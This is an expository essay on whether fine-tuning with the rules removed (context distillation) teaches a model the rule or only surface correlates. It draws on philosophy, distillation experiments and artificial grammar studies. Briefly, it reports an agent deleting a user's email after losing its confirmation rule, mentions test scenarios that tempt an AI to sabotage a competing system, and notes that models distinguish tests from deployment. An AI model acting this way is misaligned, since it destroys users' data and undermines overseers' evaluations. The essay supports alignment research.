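# Does training on rule-guided outputs teach a model the rule or only its surface?

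## What would count as learning the rule?

A language model is a computer program that takes a sequence of words, computes how probable each possible next word is, adds one of those words to the sequence and repeats. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) describes how products such as ChatGPT build sentences and whole essays this way. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are the numerical strengths of the connections inside it. Training adjusts these weights. Pre-training comes first, uses billions or trillions of examples and costs the most. Fine-tuning comes later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as training on additional data that adapts the model to a specific task or makes it more useful in general.

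A prompt is the text given to a finished model. It may include a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the conversation and that the user usually does not write. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes the system prompts of its consumer apps. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, notes that the company also publishes older versions.

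A rule in a prompt works only while it stays there. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, told an AI agent (a model with tools that let it act on a computer) to ask for confirmation before it touched her email. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that this worked for weeks in a test inbox. In the real inbox, the agent lost the instruction and started deleting everything. According to Yue's account in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, the agent lost the instruction during compaction, when the software condenses the earlier part of a long session to save space.

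So developers have a reason to move rules out of the prompt and into the weights. One way is to write down some principles, put them in a model's system prompt, and collect its answers to many requests. The developers then delete the principles from the transcripts and fine-tune a model on the remaining requests and answers. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* with scenarios that tempt an AI to misbehave, adding instructions to the system prompt while they sampled the answers and removing them before training.

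Context distillation is the general term for training a model to behave without some text in its prompt as a model does with that text. The model that sees the text is the teacher, the one trained without it is the student, and both can start as copies of the same model. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) counts the text as successfully internalised when the student behaves as if the text were still in its prompt. This standard is clear, but it doesn't specify which requests to test the student on, and choosing them is most of the difficulty.

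### A running example

One principle a model might learn is "ask before doing anything that cannot be undone". Real agents run under similar instructions. A system prompt in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) lets the model take local, reversible actions freely but requires it to check with the user before actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting files or sending messages. The prompt includes the reason that a pause does little harm, while lost work or an unintended message can do a lot.

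Suppose a developer collects answers to ordinary office requests under this principle, and every irreversible action in the collection happens to be a deletion. The assistant asks before deleting a folder but sorts a column without asking. Once the developer removes the principle, the transcripts fit both it and "ask when the request says delete" equally well. The word "delete" is a surface correlate, a feature that accompanied the rule in training and that a model could learn instead of the rule.

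| Request | Under the principle | Under the correlate |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the only copy of a report | Ask | Ask |
| Sort a column in a spreadsheet | Act | Act |
| Email an announcement to every customer | Ask | Act |
| Delete a file that has a working backup | Act | Ask |

The customer email and the backed-up file are divergent cases, in which the rule and the correlate call for different behaviour. A tester needs both, because a model that asks before everything passes the email case and a model that never asks passes the backup case.

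*DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should seek approval, similarly varies wording and stakes independently. One family of scenarios uses each of the phrases "permanently delete" and "remove" with both a disposable cache file and somebody's thesis. The benchmark also distinguishes asking for permission from asking for a missing fact. This matters for scoring because an assistant that responds to the email request with "which customer list do you mean?" has asked a question but has not sought approval.

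The phrase "cannot be undone" also needs careful definition. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes of reversibility, and an action's class can depend on the agent's environment, since whoever deploys the agent has to supply the backups. Some effects remain after any repair. For example, readers may remember a public message after its author deletes it. The backup case is a fair test only if the model has the information that a backup exists and that restoring from it works.

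### Why examples fit more than one rule

The same ambiguity arises with rules other than deletion, and with people. In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke drew a sceptical argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on rules, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets it out. Imagine a person who has never added numbers as large as 57 and now works out 68 + 57 as 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person always meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 in every other case. All the person's past sums fit both functions, so they cannot show that 125, rather than 5, is the right way to continue. Replying that the person has a general instruction in mind does not help, because the sceptic can reinterpret the instruction in the same way. Kripke called the suggestion wild but not logically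 impossible, and anyone can construct any number of others like it.

Kripke's sceptic claims that no fact about a speaker settles what the speaker meant, which is more than the question about fine-tuning requires. The developers of a fine-tuned model wrote the principle and can usually say what they want done about the customer email, but they do not know which continuation their training produced. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply the argument to language models in roughly this practical form. They argue that training data are a finite record of use and that a finite set of new test cases only makes the record longer, so good scores on both do not settle what the model will do in the next unfamiliar case. This seems right. No test can exclude every rival rule, and nobody has reason to worry about quus,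 but a test can exclude the rivals that somebody does have reason to worry about, such as "ask when the request says delete".

*Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets up an exact tie of this kind. Each training example consisted of an answer y and two numbers, always y − 2 and y + 2, so "add 2 to the first number" and "subtract 2 from the second" both fit every example. On a test pair such as 17 and 5, the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3. After ordinary fine-tuning, a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 65.3% when graded by the first rule and 34.7% when graded by the second. The arithmetic favoured neither rule, so the split must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from biases acquired in pre-training. Naming the relevant number in a sentence before each training example was not enough to make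 the model follow the intended rule reliably. Tested without that sentence, the model followed that rule only 54.2% of the time when it used the first number and 51.6% when it used the second.

The first number appeared in Chinese numerals and the second in English words, so the 65.3% could reflect a preference for the first position, for Chinese numerals, or for addition over subtraction. A divergent case distinguishes between the explanations its designer considered, but may not distinguish between others.

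A model can also learn something broader than the rule. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of the character it wants its models to have, warns about rules such as always recommending professional help when a conversation turns emotional. A model trained to follow this rule even when it doesn't help the person might become one that generally puts protecting itself before helping people. The document presents this as a risk, not an experimental result. In the running example, the broader lesson might be "avoid blame", and an assistant that had learned it would ask about many things besides the customer email.

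A model can act in accord with a rule without following it. An action accords with a rule if it is what the rule calls for, whatever produced it. Following a rule requires more. PhilPapers, an index of philosophical research, takes from Wittgenstein a sense of "rule" in which grasping the rule can help produce and explain the action. An assistant that asks before deleting the only copy of a report acts in accord with the principle even if only the word "delete" prompted it to ask.

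Budding makes finer distinctions, drawing on the philosopher Martin Davies. The weakest relation a system can have to a rule is conformity, where the rule correctly describes the system's inputs and outputs. The strongest is explicit knowledge, where the system stores the rule and looks it up. Tacit knowledge lies between them. The system has no written rule to consult, but a structure inside it corresponds to the rule and guides its behaviour. Budding gives the example of a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs and conforms equally well to a rule about ears and a rule about pupils. Testing it on a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would show which rule describes its behaviour, but not what inside the network causes that behaviour. To learn that, researchers have to examine the internals and intervene on them. Fine-tuning doesn't write a sentence into the weights for the model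 to look up, so tacit knowledge is probably the most anyone should expect from it.

### Six tests

Developers ordinarily check what a model has learned by testing it on held-out requests, which are kept out of the training data. If the assistant asks before deleting a folder that appears in no transcript, it has done more than memorise transcripts. But held-out requests usually come from the same source as the training requests, so in the running example the only irreversible actions among them are also deletions. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documented the effects of this problem in fields from medical imaging to language processing. It found that one training procedure can produce many models that get equally high scores on held-out cases but behave very differently in use.

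Divergent cases give the most direct evidence of whether a model has learned a rule or a particular rival, but somebody has to think of the rival first. For example, a model that passes the customer-email case may be reacting to the word "every", and nobody will notice until a test includes an irreversible message to one person.

In a transfer test, the rule stays the same and the surface changes. An assistant trained on office files might face bank payments, or requests in another language. The surface feature that accompanied the rule in training is now absent, whereas in a divergent case it is present but suggests the wrong answer. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) shows why the details of the test matter by distinguishing a model that has learned a task from one that has memorised the exact wording of its training prompts, and from one that has tied particular words or sentence structures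 to a subject area. Failure is ambiguous, because a model may hold the rule but not know that a certain kind of payment is final. Success is also hard to interpret if the model already asked about payments before fine-tuning, so any of these tests needs a comparison with the model before fine-tuning.

A verbal report, the learner's own statement of the rule, is useful even when it is unreliable, because it can reveal a rival rule that no tester had thought of. But a learner may state a rule without following it. Kutasov and colleagues warn that a model trained on documents about Claude's constitution may memorise the text without internalising it. A learner may also follow a rule it cannot fully state. People in artificial-grammar experiments can judge new letter strings better than chance, and psychologists dispute how much of what guides them they can put into words. When a model explains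 its own answer, Anthropic treats it as an open question whether the written steps are the ones the model took or a plausible justification for a conclusion it had already reached.

Developers can also restore the original rule to the prompt or add a changed one. Restoring the original should not change the model's behavior. *When Context Returns* (2026) calls this requirement context invariance. A changed rule should alter only the behavior it covers. If the new rule says that messages to staff need no approval, the assistant should stop asking for approval of those but keep asking about messages to customers. Passing this second test is weak evidence that the earlier training taught the principle, since the model may simply be good at following its prompt. An assistant that keeps asking about staff messages has clearly learned something, though perhaps only a habit that instructions don't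 change.

The last test is whether the model still follows the rule when doing so conflicts with another goal. For example, an announcement might have to go out within ten minutes while the user isn't answering. Kutasov and colleagues use harsher scenarios, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it, such as sabotaging a competing system's work. Such results indicate how much weight a model gives the rule against other aims. They reveal little about which rule it learned, because a model could follow "ask when the request says delete" just as persistently. Restraint in a test also may not carry over to real deployment, because models now more often tell the two apart, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

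### Between rule and surface

"Rule" and "surface" are better treated as two ends of a range. One way to describe the range is by how many features settle a decision. At one end, the assistant decides by a single feature, such as whether the action can be undone, regardless of everything else in the request. At the other end, it decides by how closely the request resembles those from training overall, with the wording, file type and tone each counting for a little.

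The running example complicates this picture, because "ask when the request says delete" also depends on a single feature. It is a strict rule, but the wrong one. Other rules fall between it and the principle. A model might ask whenever a request mentions deleting, erasing or wiping; whenever data would be lost; or whenever data would be lost or money would leave an account. Each handles more of the divergent cases than the one before, but none is the principle. A model that passes 70% of such cases could have learned one of these intermediate rules, or it could have the right rule and apply it unreliably.

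Psychologists have debated the same question. Marcus (2005), in *Opposites detract*, objects to putting rules and similarity on one continuum, because a learner can use either or both at once. An assistant might well check for reversibility and still be overcautious about the word "delete", and a single score would hide that. Hampton (2005), in *Rules and similarity*, is stricter and thinks the notion of a rule explains little unless it means an explicit belief that people can share and that controls and justifies what they do. By that standard, a model that asked at all the right moments but could not say why would not have learned a rule. This is probably too strict for a developer, since such an assistant would still have stopped before emailing every customer. The inability to explain would matter more if the developer had to predict how the assistant would handle a kind of action that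 nobody had tested.

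## How does training with the rules removed work, and what does it pin down?

Context distillation began as a way to save space in the prompt. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) introduced it at Anthropic. The context was 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words, in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. Askell and colleagues trained models, without this context, to reproduce the probabilities that their largest model gave when the conversations were in its prompt. Fine-tuning on the conversations themselves would have taught something different. For example, a model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next, but a model fine-tuned on that list learns to predict similar lists and does not start with 64.

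In the first, supervised stage of *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a model trained only to be helpful answers a request meant to draw out harm, such as one for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The model then criticises its answer under one of 16 written principles, picked at random, and rewrites it. Bai and colleagues collected four rewrites for each of 182,831 requests. They trained on the requests and rewrites but left out the first drafts, principles and criticisms, so there is no record in the training data of which principle shaped which answer. The rewrites were generally less harmful than the drafts, even though the criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated. Some good answers may therefore owe little to a correct application of the principle.

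Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, generalized the procedure. Their teacher model reads detailed instructions, works through the problem on a scratch-pad, then answers. They delete the instructions and the scratch-pad, and the student model learns to go straight from the question to the final answer. This training raised a small model's accuracy at adding numbers of up to eight digits, without written working, from 0% to 95%.

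Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, called their version "principle engraving" and used it to build an assistant named Dromedary. They gave a base model 16 principles and five worked examples. Before each answer, the model wrote "internal thoughts" that named the rules that applied. For a question about a future president, for example, it named the rules on candour and dated knowledge. Sun and colleagues deleted the principles, examples and thoughts before training. The thoughts were the most direct evidence in the transcripts of which rule applied where. Deliberative alignment, covered in a later section, keeps this kind of reasoning in the training data.

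In every version, the student learns only from what the teacher does with the text. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a clear example using arithmetic problems that call for working in base 9. When the teacher's prompt contained a full worked solution, up to 89% of the trained student's calculations were in base 9. When the prompt contained only the final answer, the share stayed below 4%, and the teacher did not work in base 9 either.

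### The objective

Write x for a request, c for the rule and y for an answer. The teacher's probabilities are p_T(y | c, x), because it reads both the rule and the request. The student's are p_S(y | x). Context distillation adjusts the student's weights to make this quantity small:

Loss = average over training requests x of KL( p_T(· | c, x) ‖ p_S(· | x) )

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For two distributions P and Q over the same options v,

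KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) ln( P(v) / Q(v) )

It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

Fine-tuning on sampled answers is a noisy way to minimise the same loss. The usual fine-tuning loss is −ln p_S(y | x), averaged over answers y sampled from the teacher. In expectation, this equals the KL divergence above plus the teacher's entropy, a measure of how varied its answers are. The student's weights don't affect the teacher's entropy, so lowering the expected fine-tuning loss also lowers the KL divergence. This holds only if the answers come directly from the prompted teacher. In Constitutional AI, they come from a cycle of criticism and rewriting, so the target is the output of that cycle.

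A single sampled answer carries much less information than the full probabilities. If the teacher would ask for confirmation 70% of the time, each sample shows only whether it asked, so the student needs many samples to recover the 70%. The full probabilities give that figure directly, but they include a value for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a vocabulary of 50,000 or more, at every position. Askell and colleagues stored only the 50 most likely tokens and grouped the rest together, while Snell and colleagues approximated the probabilities with 100 samples per position.

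KL is not symmetric. The loss above is the forward KL, with the teacher first, and swapping the two gives the reverse KL. Suppose the request is to email every customer, and the teacher has two good ways of respecting the principle. These invented numbers compare two imperfect students:

| First move | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether to send it | 49.95% | 40% | 99.8% |
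| Shows a draft for approval | 49.95% | 40% | 0.1% |
| Sends the email | 0.1% | 20% | 0.1% |
| Forward KL (nats) | | 0.22 | 2.76 |
| Reverse KL (nats) | | 0.88 | 0.68 |

Forward KL favours student A, which covers both of the teacher's good moves but emails every customer without permission one time in five. Reverse KL favours student B, which has dropped one good move and almost never sends the email. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) call forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking. They also show that under reverse KL, the push on a token shrinks as the student's own probability for that token falls, so a student that hardly ever asks for confirmation gets almost no direct push towards asking.

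The combination of loss and training data can decide whether a student picks up a rule at all. Piskorz and colleagues told a teacher to reason in Spanish. Students trained on their own answers with reverse KL mostly kept reasoning in English, while students trained with the other three combinations switched to Spanish almost completely. They suggest this happened because a teacher given a half-finished English answer still predicts that the next word will be English, whatever its instructions. They consider the result a possible benefit because the language was incidental to the task, but a developer who wanted students to follow the teacher's explicit instruction would consider it a failure.

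### Training on the student's own answers

A student trained on the teacher's answers reads only well-written beginnings. In use it has to continue from its own, including its mistakes. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, address this by letting the student write the training answers. ("On-policy" means that the training text comes from the model being trained.) One round goes as follows:

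1. Take a request x from the training set.
2. The student reads x alone and writes a complete answer y.
3. The teacher reads the rule c, the request x and the student's answer. It writes nothing of its own. At each position in y, it gives its probabilities for the next token, given everything up to that point.
4. At each position, compute the reverse KL between the student's probabilities and the teacher's, using the 256 tokens that the student rates most likely.
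5. Average over all positions in the answer, and adjust the student's weights to reduce the average.

If the student starts its answer with "I've sent", a teacher given the principle assigns "sent" a low probability, and the update makes the student less likely to write it there. Ye and colleagues ran 50 rounds of 128 answers each, normally with the teacher's weights fixed. When the teacher shared the student's changing weights, training was less stable, and a small Qwen model's accuracy on medical questions was 50.0%, compared with 56.8% with a fixed teacher.

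They tried the method on two system prompts, one for answering multiple-choice medical questions and one for judging whether a text is offensive or hateful. "Ordinary distillation" in the table means training on teacher-written answers with forward KL. All figures are percentages of 500 held-out questions.

| Task and model | No prompt | With prompt | Ordinary distillation | On-policy distillation |
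|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Safety, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Safety, Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Safety, Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

On-policy distillation did best in five of the six comparisons. The two methods differ in both which model writes the answers and the direction of the KL, so the table can't show which difference mattered. Piskorz and colleagues varied the two separately. Averaged over three reasoning tasks, their best on-policy set-up reached 72% and their best off-policy set-up 73%. Forward KL stayed between 71% and 73%, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72% depending on the other settings. On-policy training did help when they moved students to harder arithmetic puzzles.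 Their teachers were stronger models rather than prompted copies of the student, so this is only indirect evidence about Ye and colleagues' result, but it is a reason not to credit the gain to on-policy training alone. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) similarly found that the direction of the KL had two to three times the effect of on-policy sampling on the variety of a student's output.

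### Why can a student beat its prompted teacher?

In all six rows, both kinds of student beat the model that still had the prompt, which is odd if the student is only copying. The student doesn't always do better. Askell and colleagues' human raters preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time. In one of Snell and colleagues' experiments, where the context was task instructions, the student scored 34.7 on a measure of overlap with reference answers, and the teacher scored 43.4. But Sun and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model beat its prompted counterpart on alignment benchmarks, and guessed that direct training on good outputs generalises.

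Part of the gap Ye and colleagues reported comes from how they measured it. They saved a copy of the student every two rounds, or 25 copies per run, and reported the average of the three with the highest test accuracy. They made no such selection for the prompted model. The sampling error on 500 questions is about two percentage points, so picking the best copies could plausibly add a point or two, but it can't account for most of the ten points between 66.4 and 76.3.

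Practice probably accounts for more. The student trains on thousands of questions in the same format as the test, while the prompted model gets no such practice. Ye and colleagues offer this explanation for a related result on maths and games. The medical prompt fits it too, since it contains instructions to analyse the options carefully, give a rationale and be accurate, but no medical facts. The training didn't use the correct answers either, so any real gain must have come from the model making better use of knowledge it already had.

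It is less clear that the gain came from this particular prompt. Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, studied on-policy distillation in mathematics, where the teacher normally reads the correct solution to the student's problem. They instead gave the teacher the solution to a different problem and told it that the problem was different. On a 2024 mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B scored 28.5% before training, 45.0% after training with the matching solutions and 55.8% after training with solutions to different problems. With a smaller model, a single fixed example containing an error worked as well as the corrected version. But the smaller model ended up worse than before training when the context was a trivial example about 1 + 1 or physics problems. Each condition had only one training run, so small differences mean little,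 but the large ones show that a student can improve without learning what was in the teacher's context. For the medical prompt, the natural control would be a teacher with an equally careful prompt about something else.

Two other papers suggest why. *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) scored the same student answers twice, once with a correct solution in the teacher's context and once with an incorrect one, and most tokens got nearly the same target both times. The same is probably true of rules. In an answer about deleting a folder, the folder's name and the polite phrases would be about as likely without the rule, and only a few tokens depend on it. *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026) found that the contexts that made a teacher best at solving problems were not the ones that helped its student most. Worked examples barely raised the teacher's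 success rate above the 46% it had with no context, yet they helped the student more than the full solution did. The paper's explanation is that the examples make the teacher better at scoring the steps the student wrote.

A prompt can also make a model perform worse. In *UniSD* (2026), adding examples to the prompt lowered a model's score on a coding test from 80.5 to 76.2 or 73.8, depending on the examples. Over all six tests, the distilled student scored 73.3 without any prompt, against 69.0 for the best prompted set-up. A student can therefore outscore its prompted teacher without having learned the rule better than the teacher applied it.

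### What the loss leaves open

Ye and colleagues also checked their students outside the training task. After training on maths and games, students took IF-Eval, a test of whether a model obeys explicit instructions in its prompt, such as a limit on length. A student trained on a simple navigation game scored 67.1 after on-policy distillation and 65.1 after ordinary distillation, against 67.3 before training. This is a useful check that training has not damaged an ability the model already had, but it doesn't test whether the student applies what it learned anywhere else. The students trained on system prompts did not take IF-Eval. Their only check outside the task was for one student trained on the safety prompt, which then answered medical questions. It too measured forgetting. (Piskorz and colleagues found that forgetting depended mainly on the learning rate, the size of each adjustment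 to the weights, and hardly at all on who wrote the answers.)

The yes-or-no accuracy scores also cannot show which of the safety prompt's five guidelines the student learned. The guidelines cover factual accuracy, separating fact from opinion, recognising tone, weighing several sides, and the format of the answer. Without the prompt, the small Llama model scored only 30.7% on questions where guessing should get about half right, so much of its later gain may have come from learning to answer in the required format.

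These gaps arise because the loss is an average over training requests, so a request that never occurs in training contributes nothing to it. Suppose two students respond identically to every office request in the transcripts, but one asks before sending an email to all customers and the other sends it without asking. If no transcript involves an email, their losses are equal. Training will still change how a student handles emails, because the same weights handle every request, but the loss doesn't steer that change towards the principle. On-policy sampling doesn't help here, because it adds new answers to the training data, including bad ones, but the requests still come from the same list.

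Snell and colleagues ran an experiment in which a student used this freedom. They gave each of four classification tasks a number. The teacher read a task's full instructions, while the student saw only its number. The researchers then reshuffled the numbers and trained again. In one version, each task came with its own kind of text, as if judging sentiment always used movie reviews and spotting sport always used news articles, so a surface feature, the kind of text, correlated with the number. In the other version, every kind of text appeared under every number.

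With the correct number, the two students scored 68% and 70%, so that test alone would have made them look equal. With the wrong number, the first student still scored 61% on the task that usually went with the text, while the second scored 16%. The first student was therefore mostly ignoring the number.

*Doc-to-LoRA* uses many generated queries for each context because distilling through a single query risks overfitting. Askell and colleagues went further and distilled their prompt over a mixture of general text and questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. But varied requests can still lack a divergent case, as ten thousand different requests to delete things would. The student also never reads the rule during training, so restoring the prompt later can do harm, which is the subject of *When Context Returns*.

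### How much evidence does a divergent case carry?

The running example can be put into numbers. Imagine an ideal learner that considers only two hypotheses about the assistant in the transcripts: the principle of asking before anything irreversible, and the correlate of asking when the request says "delete". Suppose the assistant slips on 5% of requests, so that under either hypothesis the expected behaviour occurs 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule,

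ln(posterior odds) = ln(prior odds) + Σ ln( P(behaviour | principle) / P(behaviour | correlate) )

where the odds are those of the principle against the correlate, and the sum runs over the transcripts.

Suppose a user asks the assistant to delete the only copy of a report. Under both hypotheses, the probability that the assistant asks first is 0.95, and the probability that it deletes the report without asking is 0.05. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 in either case and its logarithm is 0, so even ten thousand such transcripts would not change the odds between the hypotheses.

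Suppose the assistant asks before emailing every customer. This has a probability of 0.95 under the principle and 0.05 under the correlate. The ratio is 19, so the case provides ln(19), or about 2.9 nats, of evidence for the principle. If the learner initially considers the correlate 99 times as likely as the principle, perhaps because it is simpler, one such case raises the probability of the principle from 1% to 16%, two raise it to 78%, and three to 99%. Under the principle, the assistant slips on 5% of divergent cases, and each slip provides 2.9 nats of evidence for the correlate. The average gain per case is therefore 0.95 × 2.9 − 0.05 × 2.9, or about 2.65 nats, which is the KL divergence between the two hypotheses' predictions.

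These nats are evidence against only this one correlate. No number of customer emails would distinguish the principle from "ask when the request mentions deleting or emailing".

The teacher's full probabilities can reveal more than its sampled answers. Suppose it is 99% likely to ask before deleting somebody's thesis and 80% likely to ask before deleting an old draft. It usually asks in both cases, but the difference is evidence that something besides the word "delete" affects whether it asks.

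A real network may not behave like this ideal learner, for two reasons. First, it can learn the correlate and memorise three customer emails as exceptions, which fits the transcripts as well as the principle does. Second, training reduces the average loss, whereas the ideal learner adds up the evidence. If three transcripts in 10,000 are divergent, the ideal learner has about 8 nats of evidence for the principle and switches to it. But if we treat each answer as a single choice between asking and acting, a student that has learned only the correlate has an average loss just 0.0008 nats higher than one that has learned the principle. Training may end after 50 rounds of small adjustments, before so slight a difference has much effect.

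The starting odds are also unknown. They depend on the network's pre-training and design, and the two-thirds to one-third split Gao and colleagues found between addition and subtraction shows that they need not be even. The results of real training also depend on the direction of the KL and the learning rate, while an ideal learner's conclusion would not. Snell and colleagues' mixed texts were divergent cases, and they worked, so networks do respond to such evidence. But a developer can't use the formula to work out how many divergent cases a particular network will need.

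## Do people who see only examples learn the rule or its fragments?

Since the 1960s, psychologists have tested people on a task much like the student model's. Participants study strings of letters that follow a hidden rule, usually with instructions only to memorise them. The experimenter then tells them that the strings followed rules, without saying which, and asks them to sort new strings by whether they follow the rules too. Usually half of them do, so guessing scores 50%. Most groups do better than that, though not by much, and people can put little of the rule into words. *Does complexity matter?* (Schiff and Katan, 2014) collected average scores from 56 experiments, including 47%, 62% and 74.8%.

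### A small grammar worked by hand

The hidden rule is a finite-state grammar, a chart of points with one-way arrows between them and a letter on each arrow. Following the arrows from the entrance to an exit spells a legal string.

An invented grammar might allow two kinds of string. One kind starts with M, continues with one or more Ts, and ends with X. The other starts with V, continues with one or more Ts, and ends with R. So MTTX and VTTR are legal, but MTTR isn't, because a string that starts with M has to end with X.

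Suppose two learners study MTX, MTTX, MTTTX, VTR, VTTR and VTTTR. One remembers only the five different pairs of neighbouring letters in these strings (MT, VT, TT, TX, TR), and the other remembers only the seven different triples (MTT, MTX, VTT, VTR, TTT, TTX, TTR). Each accepts a new string if every chunk in it is familiar.

| New string | Legal? | Learner with pairs | Learner with triples |
|---|---|---|---|
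| MTTTTX | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| MTTTTTX | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| VTTTTR | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| VTTTTTR | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| MXTX | No | Rejects | Rejects |
| VTRT | No | Rejects | Rejects |
| MTR | No | Accepts | Rejects |
| MTTTTR | No | Accepts | Accepts |
| Score | | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

Neither learner knows this grammar's central rule, that the first letter decides the last. Both would still score 100% on a test whose illegal strings were all like MXTX, but only 50% if they were all like MTTTTR. MTTTTR is a divergent case, in the sense used for the assistant that asks before deleting, and the score depends on how many such cases the tester includes.

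The standard materials in artificial grammar research use five letters, with 20 strings to study and 50 to sort as legal or illegal. Hardly any of the test strings distinguish people who learned the rule from people who learned only fragments. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, worked out that a person who knew just the legal first letters and all the legal pairs of letters could sort 49 of the 50 test strings correctly, all except VRRRM.

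### The case for abstraction

Arthur Reber, who coined the term "implicit learning" in 1967, held that people unconsciously learn the structure of the grammar itself, which particular letters merely fill. His best evidence was a 1969 finding, recounted by Dienes and Altmann in *Transfer of implicit knowledge across domains*, that people who had memorised strings from a grammar found it easier to memorise further strings from it, even when these used a completely different set of letters. This seems hard to explain if people learn only fragments, because someone who has stored MT and TX has no obvious use for them when judging BFFG.

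Later experimenters had people sort the changed strings rather than memorise them. In 1995, Altmann, Dienes and Goode also switched between sight and hearing. In their first experiment, people who had studied letter strings sorted sequences of musical tones, with each letter replaced by a tone, and scored 56%. People who had studied tones and then sorted letter strings scored 54%. Control groups scored 49% on the tones and 50% on the letters. People who had studied random tones scored 48% on letter strings. The team also found transfer between graphic symbols and nonsense syllables.

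These effects are small, so it matters a lot how well untrained people do. Redington and Chater (1996), in *Transfer in Artificial Grammar Learning*, point out that most of the early experiments had no untrained group. The untrained groups that were tested did not always score 50%. Dulany and colleagues observed 56% in 1984, Redington and Chater 57%, and Dienes 60%. That is as high as most of the transfer scores.

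People have managed to sort strings from a grammar they had never seen, and Dulany guessed that this was because some of the legal strings were already familiar, such as MTV, the name of the music channel. People can also learn from the test itself. In the standard materials, every legal string starts with M or V, but 8 of the 25 illegal ones don't, so those eight look odd to anyone paying attention. In 1994, Pierre Perruchet used such results to argue that nobody had conclusively shown transfer to new letters.

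Better experiments have since mostly answered that objection, which was fair at the time. In one by Mark St. John and David Shanks, people scored 59% with changed letters, 60% with the original ones and 51% without relevant training. Dienes and Altmann used a neater design with two grammars. Half of their 48 volunteers studied strings from each grammar, then all of them sorted the same 58 strings, 29 from each. Strings that were legal for one group were illegal for the other, so noticing that there were two kinds couldn't raise the overall average above 50% unless people also carried something over from training. The strings were sequences of coloured squares or of colour names, and Redington and Chater report transfer scores above 60% in both directions.

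People usually score lower after a change of symbols. In the last of Altmann and colleagues' experiments, the averages were 71% with the same symbols and 65% with new ones. In another experiment that Dienes and Altmann describe, people who had studied numbers as digits scored 66% on digits and 57% on the same kind of numbers written as words. Some of what people learn may be specific to the symbols they studied, or they may just have trouble matching the new symbols to the old ones.

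### The case for fragments

Perruchet and Pacteau gave some people only fragments to study. One group studied the 20 standard strings for ten minutes, while another spent the same time on a list of 51 letter pairs, in roughly the proportions in which the pairs occur in the strings. Everyone then sorted the standard test strings. Across all of these, people who had seen whole strings scored 63.3% or 60.2%, depending on their instructions, and people who had seen pairs scored 57.2%. But some illegal strings began with an illegal letter, which nobody could detect from a list of pairs. Without those strings, the averages were 59.3% for whole strings and 61.0% for pairs.

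The pair group did as well as the others, even though it could not have learned the grammar. But the experimenters had told the pair group that half of the test strings consisted entirely of pairs from the list, so these people knew what to look for, while the others knew only that there were rules. The two groups may therefore have reached equal scores by judging the strings in different ways.

The second experiment is harder to dismiss, because everyone studied whole strings and only the test strings varied. Of the 72 test strings, 24 were legal, 24 contained a pair that never occurs in the grammar, and 24 contained only legal pairs but had one in the wrong place. The last kind are divergent cases, like MTTTTR above. Perruchet and Pacteau scored people by the percentage of illegal strings they rejected minus the percentage of legal strings they rejected, so guessing gives 0 and perfect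 sorting gives 100. People scored 19.6 on the strings with an illegal pair and 7.0 on the strings with a misplaced pair.

Most of what people knew was therefore about pairs. But Perruchet and Pacteau had predicted that people would learn nothing about the misplaced pairs, and the score of 7.0 on these was reliably better than that of controls who had studied random strings. Much of this advantage came from strings that began with the misplaced pair, where the score was 14.0, compared with 5.5 when the pair came later.

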